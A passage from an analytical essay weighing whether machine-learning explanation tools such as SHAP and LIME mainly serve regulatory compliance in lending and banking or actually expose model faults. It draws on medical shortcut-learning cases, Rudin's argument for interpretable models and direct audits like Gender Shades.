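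The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 documents withdrawn that day. It considers many of them still valuable in litigation, and its guide for consumer lawyers explains how to keep using them in court (NCLC, 2025). The law firm Venable also expects federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders do (*CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give their actual reasons. But the bureau has withdrawn its plainest statement that a lender must check its explanation method against the model, which makes it easier for lenders to comply with an untested explanation.

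The best-known test of commercial tools for this purpose comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University. In work first published in 2022, they evaluated tools from seven companies and open-source methods on models that predicted whether borrowers would default. They asked whether the tools could help a lender write adverse action notices, look for unlawful discrimination and manage model risk. In one test for the notices, they changed the inputs that a tool had named and checked whether this moved the prediction more than changing other inputs did.

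Some of the tools gave reliable information, but none was best at every task, and the results depended on how the lender used them. Removing the inputs that the tools identified as causing a gap between groups was less effective against discrimination than using software to search automatically for a fairer model. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still listed inaccurate and unstable explanations among the weaknesses of such methods.

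In the evaluation, a good tool did identify inputs that changed the prediction, which counts against the crudest version of the compliance view, that the explanations are only for show. But the researchers based their tasks on lenders' legal duties, and a tool could do well on the notices without preventing any wrongful refusals.

### What bank supervisors expect

In model risk management, developers document a model's purpose, data, assumptions and limits, and separate validators test it and question its logic. Explanation tools fit most naturally into validation, where a validator can compare a SHAP ranking with what a credit officer would expect. Internal auditors come last, and most guidelines expect them only to check that the bank follows the procedure properly. Such an auditor needs to see that the validator examined an explanation, but has no particular reason to examine it again.

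Few supervisors have written down what they want from explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and only a couple mentioned explainability. It is implicit in the others, because a board can't challenge a model it doesn't understand, and a validator can't judge whether a model is conceptually sound without some account of its logic.

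A requirement to explain how a model reached its result, if read strictly, may be impossible to meet for deep neural networks, because nobody can conclusively attribute their outputs to combinations of inputs. Under the guidelines, banks should also apply stricter controls to riskier models, and complexity counts as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that this makes explanation most important for the models that lack it. The guidelines differ on models from outside suppliers. The Emirates' central bank considers a model unfit for use if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information.

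When nobody can meet a rule as written, people look for a substitute, and international insurance supervisors have suggested one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by the supervisors' association, which proposes that a supervisor could allow a complex AI system if the insurer also uses a tool such as SHAP or LIME. The association adds that such tools have limits, and that simpler models may be better where the risk is high. But an insurer could still meet the basic condition by installing software. The association's paper also includes a sample message for customers, in which driving history had a 40% impact on a premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. A customer can understand this message but can't tell from it whether the premium was right.

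In a paper that gives their own views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose instead that supervisors openly accept trade-offs between explainability and performance. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms a simpler one in various scenarios. A model that fell slightly short on explainability could then get a waiver if its performance was clearly and significantly better. The waiver would come with safeguards: frequent stability tests, some run by outsiders, monitoring of outputs, human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. For models that set a bank's minimum capital, supervisors could allow their use only for certain types of exposure, or set a minimum for the result.

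The proposal partly supports the compliance view. It would let testing, monitoring and a stop switch make up for a missing explanation, which suggests that these supervisory experts don't regard explanation as indispensable to safety. They still want explanations for critical uses, partly because unexplained models can hide discrimination or underpriced risk. They also call for supervisors to train their staff to understand the explanations that firms submit, and warn that this will be hard. Supervisors who can't judge an explanation's quality can check only that the bank has submitted one.

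US regulators have since loosened their guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced new joint guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance. The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk, in which it had told banks to decide whether a model's level of explainability suited its use. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and still covers validation, including whether a model is conceptually sound. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as too new and fast-changing. The OCC says the guidance is unenforceable and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it.

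This weakens the claim that rules create the demand, at least on paper and for US banks. A commentator in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* doubts that much will change in practice. The 2011 text was also officially guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. The commentator expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test and monitor generative AI, and the three agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. Banks therefore have a reason to keep whatever records they can, because they expect questions but don't know what those questions will be.

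### Buying what an auditor can see

The last step of the argument, from rules to purchases, has the least direct evidence. Some people in the 2020 and 2023 interviews wanted explanations for audits or regulation, and the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues list didn't judge explanations by the faults they revealed. That omission is consistent with the explanation itself being the product, but also with engineers never finding time to measure anything.

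*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) gives a recent example of how a wish for auditable numbers can shape a tool. It describes a fraud detection model that checked 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. Auditors asked why the model had refused one particular transaction. The firm had both SHAP and LIME, but its staff couldn't show that the explanation met the standard required by banking rules. Pathak proposes a score for the share of decisions that the firm can't explain well enough. On the day of the audit, that share was 23%.

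Half of each explanation's quality score depends on how much of the prediction's variation the top few inputs cover, 30% on how far SHAP and LIME agree, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. A firm could improve all three measures without blocking fewer honest customers' payments. SHAP and LIME can also agree and both be wrong. Pathak is an independent researcher working alone who doesn't name the firm, and he misstates when the AI Act's Article 13 takes effect, so his account is weak evidence that the audit happened as he describes. The score's design is better evidence, because readers can check for themselves that it measures readiness for an audit.

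Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argue that the UK needs a statutory right to explanation for credit applicants, which they say the US, Canada, the EU, China and Poland already provide in some circumstances. Yet most UK financial firms with AI were using explanation methods in 2024, so applicants' rights can't be the whole reason for adoption. The demand may have come from UK bank supervisors, whose 2023 model risk principles count a lack of explainability towards a model's complexity. It may also have come from engineers who wanted to debug their models.

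### How compliance can produce safety

The main reply is that work done only to satisfy a rule can still find faults. Validation requires someone other than the developer to examine the model. Documentation requires the developer to write down assumptions, which colleagues can then dispute. A right to contest a decision brings in the person it affects, who knows better than anyone whether the data about her are correct.

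The invented lender example shows how an applicant could contest a decision. Suppose a credit bureau had recorded one of the applicant's card limits as £500 instead of £5,000, which is why card balances earned 30 points. With the first letter, the applicant would see card balances at the top, know that they were low, and be able to dispute the record, which would likely lead to a correction. The second letter also complies, but it doesn't mention card balances, so the error would probably go uncorrected.

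There is evidence that disputes correct data. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission of about 1,000 consumers, roughly one in five got a credit bureau to correct an error by disputing it. The researchers helped participants read their credit reports, so unaided applicants would probably find fewer errors. The study also concerned errors in people's records, not faults in a model. An applicant can recognise a debt that isn't hers, but she cannot tell whether the model gives debt too much weight.

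CK's case gives the reply only limited support. Her right to an explanation did expose a contradiction between what Dun & Bradstreet told her and what it told the phone operator, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and it led to a ruling that binds courts across the EU. But the judgment doesn't record that the company corrected her score or changed its scoring method, which are the results that would count as safety improvements.

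Notices are also limited because lenders send them to people they refuse. Someone who gets a loan she can't repay receives no list of reasons and has no cause to contest the decision until she falls behind. A duty to explain refusals can therefore expose wrongful refusals, but it gives the lender little help in finding the bad loans its model approved, which is the job of validation and monitoring.

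For validation, the argument rests mostly on reasoning and history. The American Banker commentator attributes part of the losses of 2008 to banks using risk models without enough independent challenge, and says that regulators wrote the 2011 guidance to prevent a repeat. This is a good argument for validation in general, but it has little bearing on explanation tools, since a validator can challenge a model by testing it on a simulated crash. The commentator also notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, yet both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Having these procedures did not ensure that anyone used them to challenge what the company was doing.

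A direct test would compare how often banks changed or withdrew models because of an explanation, before and after a duty to explain took effect. Nobody seems to have published one, but regulators in the US and Canada have made one possible. US banks have had looser guidance since April 2026. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. If compliance drives the use of explanation tools, we would expect US banks to use them less where no other law requires them, and Canadian banks to use them more. If the tools also prevent harm, we would expect Canadian banks to start repairing faults they had previously missed.

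## The case that explanation tools find faults other tests miss

Explanation tools could improve safety even if most organisations buy them for compliance. People who defend them on safety grounds rely on an argument about test data and a few well-documented cases, most of them medical.

### Why a test set can share a shortcut

Developers usually train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers often assume the data a system receives in use will follow the same distribution. If that assumption is wrong, a high test score may come from a shortcut, as it did when Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on message headers.

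A hypothetical hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable scanner, which leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark is on 90% of the images that show pneumonia and 10% of the others. At a second hospital, the mark is on half of the images in both groups. One model predicts pneumonia from the mark alone. Another uses the lungs and is right 85% of the time at either hospital.

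| Model | Accuracy on test images from the first hospital | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the mark | 90% | 50% |
| Reads the lungs | 85% | 85% |

The mark is present when $s=1$, and the patient has pneumonia when $y=1$. The first model is right whenever $s=y$, so a test at the first hospital measures its accuracy there, $P_1(s=y)$, but patients at the second hospital depend on $P_2(s=y)$. A larger test set from the first hospital would only measure the 90% more precisely. The developer would also choose the wrong model, because the one that reads the mark scores five points higher. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that performance can drop sharply when such a cue changes or disappears, especially for minority groups.

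An explanation avoids this problem because it is about which parts of the input affect the output, not how often the output is right. A heat map centred on the corner mark would look odd to a radiologist even if every diagnosis in the test were correct. Testing on the second hospital's images would also expose the fault, but the developer may not have those images, and even if it did, it couldn't tell from a low score alone what had gone wrong.

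The argument is strongest when the second hospital has the same shortcut as the first, because outside data won't reveal it, or when nobody suspects the mark. A direct test, such as covering the mark and running the model again, requires someone to suspect it already, whereas an explanation can draw attention to it.

### A pattern that other hospitals would share

The best case for the safety view began in the mid-1990s, with a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model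 ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

The project was also testing a method that learns readable rules, and one rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The researchers recognised that this was medically backwards and found that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

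The researchers kept the neural networks out of the planned clinical trial and went ahead with models they could read. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatics. They rejected the networks because the networks might have learned similar patterns that the researchers didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

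Caruana and colleagues later showed that this worry was reasonable. They trained an additive model, with a few terms for pairs of inputs, on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death. The original researchers hadn't recognised either of the new patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but said the patterns needed further investigation.

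Outside data would probably not have exposed the asthma fault. A second hospital that also rushed asthmatics to intensive care would have recorded the same low death rate, and the model would have passed the test. The model accurately predicted what happened to patients under the usual care, and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to change that care. Caruana (2022) makes this point in the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calling the unrepaired model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

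It is less clear that the project needed an explanation tool. The warning came from a second model that people could read, and nobody had explained the neural network. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, while an earlier set of slides, *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), uses "probably". The researchers could have checked by running a network twice on the same patients, once with asthma in the record and once without. A table of death rates for each of the dataset's 46 inputs would probably also have shown the pattern, although someone would still have had to notice that it was strange.

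None of the models was in use yet, so no deployed system changed. But the finding did keep a model out of a trial on real patients, and few of the later cases had a comparable effect. The finding is also stronger evidence for readable models than for post-hoc explanations of black boxes.

### A tag that nobody had noticed

A post-hoc explanation did reveal the fault in the horse classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by its local patterns. Both recognised horses in the test images with excellent accuracy.

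To see what the classifiers relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from a classifier's output and passes it backwards through each stage of the calculation, dividing it among the values that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The shares $R_p$ add up to the output $f(x)$ for the image $x$:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

For the neural network, the resulting heat map covered the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it covered the lower left corner of the photograph, where a tag named the image's source. The researchers checked the collection and found the tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. It was distinctive of that class, and nobody had noticed it because people rarely look through a collection of that size.

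To test this, they cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier switched from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand language but was relying on the facial expressions of the people questioning it.

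The direct test matters because a heat map alone may mislead. *Feature salience* (2026), whose experiments include images with watermarks, concludes that what stands out in the input, rather than what is informative for the task, drives explanations. A heat map might therefore highlight a tag that the classifier doesn't depend on. Here the heat map raised the suspicion that the classifier depended on the tag, and an ordinary experiment with the Ferrari proved it.

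Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that groups them by similar patterns. It found the source tag again without anyone specifying what to look for. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the software that prepared them filled in the borders. On pictures of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected the output.

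A person could have found the tag by looking through a few dozen horse pictures, but apparently nobody had. The Fisher vector classifier would probably have scored lower on photographs from a source without the tag, but someone would still have had to work out why. Finding the tag had no effect on safety, since this was a research model on a benchmark and nobody was relying on it. The case supports the claim that explanations can find an unsuspected shortcut, but not the claim that they prevent harm.

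### Failures that outside data showed first

In the COVID-19 case, ordinary testing showed that there was a problem. During the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in 2021. They used 408 positive images from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the labels, would let a model identify which patients had COVID-19.

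The models did well on held-back images from the same collection but lost half of their predictive performance on images from a Spanish region. So before DeGrave and colleagues had used any explanation tool, they had good reason to think the models relied on shortcuts. They also ruled out some other causes. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection.

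Explanation tools then helped identify the shortcuts. Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a generative network, which produces new images, to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways but frequently added or removed the letters too. When the researchers swapped the letters between positive and negative images by hand, the predictions changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

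Other researchers have found the same kind of fault without explanation tools. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers, so those classifiers can't have been relying on the lungs for the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest X-ray data sets* (2023) describes classifiers that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. The researchers found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public dataset, but found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. These tests take few resources, but each can detect only the kind of fault that someone thought to test for.

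DeGrave and colleagues nonetheless conclude that outside data aren't enough, because some shortcuts hold in more than one place. Their models relied on how patients were positioned, and this differed between positive and negative images in both collections. They also showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam across both collections, so models could use these as shortcuts, but this doesn't show that the COVID-19 models did. The paper's estimate that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease is therefore less certain than the measured loss of half.

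Explanations can also be hard to interpret or miss shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), SHAP maps showed a model using pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, which a doctor can recognise at once as a shortcut. But when the researchers hid the heart, the maps highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. The researchers also warn that SHAP may miss shortcuts spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

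DeGrave and colleagues were studying their own replicas, so they had no deployed system to change. There were probably few deployed systems anyway. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

A later audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), came closer to products that people use. It examined five classifiers that separate melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps for consumers, and a third was an early version of an academic classifier whose later version gained approval for use in Europe. The auditors couldn't include some other classifiers because the developers declined to share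 their full models.

The audit had four steps:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to alter a photograph just enough to change the classifier's answer, while keeping the picture realistic.
2. They made pairs of altered images from the same photograph, one that the classifier judged benign and one that it judged malignant.
3. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which image was which, noted how the images in each pair differed.
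4. The researchers counted the differences over thousands of images to see what tended to push each classifier towards either answer.

All five classifiers used darker pigmentation in the lesion, as dermatologists do. But they also responded to things with little or no established medical meaning, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink that skin looked. To test the effect of pinkness, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker made one classifier more likely to classify lesions as benign and one of the apps more likely to classify them as malignant. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter the result for the same mole.

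Saliency maps would probably have missed most of this, because pinkness and pigmentation have no separate location for a heat map to mark. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a university article about the audit, senior researcher Su-In Lee says such maps suit many other uses but not dermatology. Whether explanation tools improve safety therefore depends on which tool an organisation uses, and the one that worked here needed ten generative models and many hours of specialists' time.

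Testing on outside data again revealed the problem first. Before generating any images, DeGrave and colleagues tested the five classifiers on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, which none of the developers had used for training, and none performed satisfactorily. An earlier study had found that such classifiers do worse on dark skin. The audit added a possible reason, since darker surrounding skin tended to push the classifiers towards "malignant", though the researchers couldn't separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting. They sensibly suggest that developers use the method to debug a classifier before paying for slow tests at several hospitals. But they don't report that the maker of either app changed or withdrew it.

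### Reports from systems in use

In all four cases, researchers or doctors they recruited read the explanations, and none of these readers was responsible for a system in daily use. Better evidence would be a report from a hospital, lender or manufacturer whose staff used an explanation to find a fault in a live system before complaints or monitoring revealed it, and then fixed it.

Such reports from 2025 and 2026 seem to be rare, and the research literature contains no clear example. Lenders and car makers may have found faults this way and kept them private. There may be little to report yet in medical imaging, where studies that try explanation methods with doctors are largely at the research or prototype stage, according to *Explainable AI in medicine* (2025).

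The recent examples mostly concern datasets and research models. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a benchmark for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks, reports a SHAP analysis of a model trained on an early version of its data. The columns that defined the labels, together with altered copies of those columns, accounted for 99.7% of the importance. The model was only reconstructing the rule that had produced the labels, and its accuracy had hidden this. The designers could have found the problem by comparing the labelling rule with the list of inputs, but they noticed it only after running SHAP, which is some evidence that people overlook easily visible faults. They found it before anyone could rely on the model.

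A comment moderation study is less convincing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier to find toxic comments. They report that SHAP and a similar method revealed limitations that overall scores don't show, such as too much weight on single angry or political words. The classifier was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, but it missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones (38%), which an ordinary count of errors shows. Reading the missed comments might also have shown that many were indirect or sarcastic. Dhara and Sheth picked the examples they explained and didn't compare the explanations with simply reading the errors.

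For models in service, an explanation may be more useful after another method has detected a problem. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using XAI* (2024) deals with large production models that predict how users will engage with content. Engineers can see directly from click data that the predictions have drifted. The explanation method then helps them find the input responsible, which can shorten the failure.

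### The searches that nobody publishes

The main weakness of all this evidence is that researchers publish successes. A team that spends a week studying heat maps and finds nothing has nothing to publish, and neither does a team whose tool missed a fault that users discovered later. If the literature contains ten good cases, the tools helped half the teams if 20 had looked for faults, but only one in 200 if 2,000 had looked. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the real success rate, which an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a tool.

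False alarms go unreported for the same reason. A developer may see an odd heat map, reject a sound model and never learn that the map was wrong. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) says that medical imaging lacks methods for proving an explanation false, which makes such mistakes hard to catch. The findings about the source tag and the X-ray letters are convincing because the researchers altered those features and saw the predictions change, but not every team runs that test.

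The published cases may also be unusually easy. DeGrave and colleagues chose COVID-19 models whose training data were close to the worst possible because sick and healthy patients came from different sources, so they had good reason to expect a shortcut. An engineer checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether it contains a fault. Measuring how well explanations work in that situation requires a controlled test with planted faults.

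## The case for simpler models and direct testing instead

Some critics think post-hoc explanation is the wrong tool for safety, even if it sometimes finds a fault. Some of them would replace the black-box model with one that people can understand, while others would keep it and judge it by its results.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use inherently interpretable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. She starts from the argument that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the black box. Afroogh and colleagues later repeated this argument. If explanations agree with the black box 90% of the time, they are wrong the other 10%, and someone who reads a single explanation can't tell whether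 it is right.

Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may be wrong about how the model produced them. Suppose a black box uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in US data, so a simple model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. Treating that model as an explanation would suggest that the black box predicts an arrest because the person is black, although the black box never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The objection is weaker against SHAP, which divides a prediction only among the model's own inputs and so couldn't attribute it to race here.

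COMPAS also needs more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

If each input has a 1% chance of being mistyped, a model with three inputs has about a 3% chance of using at least one wrong value. An explanation of the score could be perfectly faithful to the calculation even if an input was mistyped. COMPAS also does not take into account how serious the current charge is. Many judges may not realise this, but they would see it at once if they could read the model.

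Rudin's alternative comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the error rate on $n$ past cases, and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list makes each kind of error there about as often as COMPAS does.

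However, Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore suggests that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but provides little evidence about whether a complex model would be more accurate.

She is also optimistic more generally, because limited data usually allow many different models to fit about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and expects a large and varied set to include at least one that people can read. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model that people could read performed just as well and won a prize. But a readable model that fits as well may not exist for a given dataset, and finding one may take a lot of computation.

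### How much accuracy readable models give up

The evidence is best for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a named input. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

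A larger comparison is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard of models on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank themselves. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of datasets on which A beats B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from a Chinese AI company, includes the leaderboard with 99 entries. The last column below shows the formula applied to their ratings.

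| Model | Can people read it? | Elo rating | Expected share of datasets where the additive model beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model | No | 1,957 | 2% |
| LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting | No | 1,411 | 29% |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | Yes | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | No | 1,173 | 61% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 82% |

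All of these ratings except Kumo-Tabular's are for blends of several tuned versions. A single tuned version of the additive model, which would be easier to read, has a rating of 1,220.

Tabular foundation models hardly existed when Rudin wrote. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial, so they can make predictions from a new table without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of one such model, calls their processing opaque and notes that most work on interpreting tabular models only ranks inputs after the fact. Some researchers are trying to make these foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, that uses a foundation model to draw the curves of an additive model in one step.

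Elo ratings count even narrow wins. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an additive model, 0.8439 for the gradient boosting method CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. Both black boxes would count as winners, but the larger gap, 0.001, is a fifth of the margin the researchers had chosen in advance. The additive model also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

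A readable model may also become more accurate as people correct it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team correct the data and abandon false assumptions, which significantly improved the predictions. Leaderboards don't measure this kind of improvement because every model gets the same data.

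Finding a suitable readable model takes extra work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as default or repayment, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would perform best. A lender would therefore have to try several, and the methods that search for the smallest model took much longer to train.

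Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on the organisation deploying the model and predicts that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet it. The new leaderboard makes that less certain for tabular data. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate readable models are on the same task, fits the evidence better because the accuracy gap varies between datasets. A hospital would probably accept a 0.001 drop in performance for a model its doctors could read, but it should not accept a readable model that would miss many more cancers.

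A readable formula over raw pixels would be useless for classifying images, since no single pixel means anything. Rudin points instead to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. One might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. These networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on, and the comparisons determine the answer. But a deep network still computes the resemblance, so a person can see that it treats two heads as similar, but not whether the beak or the lighting is the reason.

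Readable models are harder still to build for language, because a word's effect depends on the words around it, and nobody has one that can draft a letter as well as a language model. Generative AI now makes up more than half of UK financial firms' systems, so Rudin's advice covers less of what organisations use.

### Judging a system by its results

People who favour testing black boxes over replacing them often compare AI with medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both drugs because experience and trials show that patients benefit. London concludes that requiring explanations from an AI system could harm patients if it meant using a less accurate system.

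The comparison with drugs is weak because a model's accuracy can change with the scanner or the mix of patients, while aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. Drug trials also usually assign treatments at random, but developers test many models only on old records. London's argument supports black boxes that have passed tests of similar quality, and most have not passed such tests.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that an explanation of a single diagnosis leaves the doctor to guess what it means. A heat map may highlight an area of lung that contains both signs of disease and irrelevant detail, and the doctor is likely to assume that the model used the signs of disease. They recommend thorough validation in different settings rather than relying on such explanations. They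 still consider explanation tools useful for developers who are troubleshooting or auditing a model, so they can accept the horse classifier as a success for those tools.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination, which they may be able to achieve more directly. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its error rates for different groups of customers. Afroogh and colleagues (2026) similarly want qualified experts to verify predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and want users to rely on a system because it performs consistently, not because they feel they understand it.

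Two well-known audits found serious faults in commercial systems through direct testing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It compared Black and white patients who had the same score. Near the top of the scale, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses. The algorithm predicted future cost as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

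SHAP would probably not have revealed this fault. The algorithm didn't use race, and a chart that put past spending at the top would have looked sensible for a model that predicts spending. The mistake was the choice of what to predict. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

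In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from six countries and looked only at the systems' answers. None of the systems was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported in *Actionable Auditing* that the companies had since released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. The bad publicity probably helped, but products in use changed after the audit, and the published cases for explanation tools mostly lack evidence of that kind.

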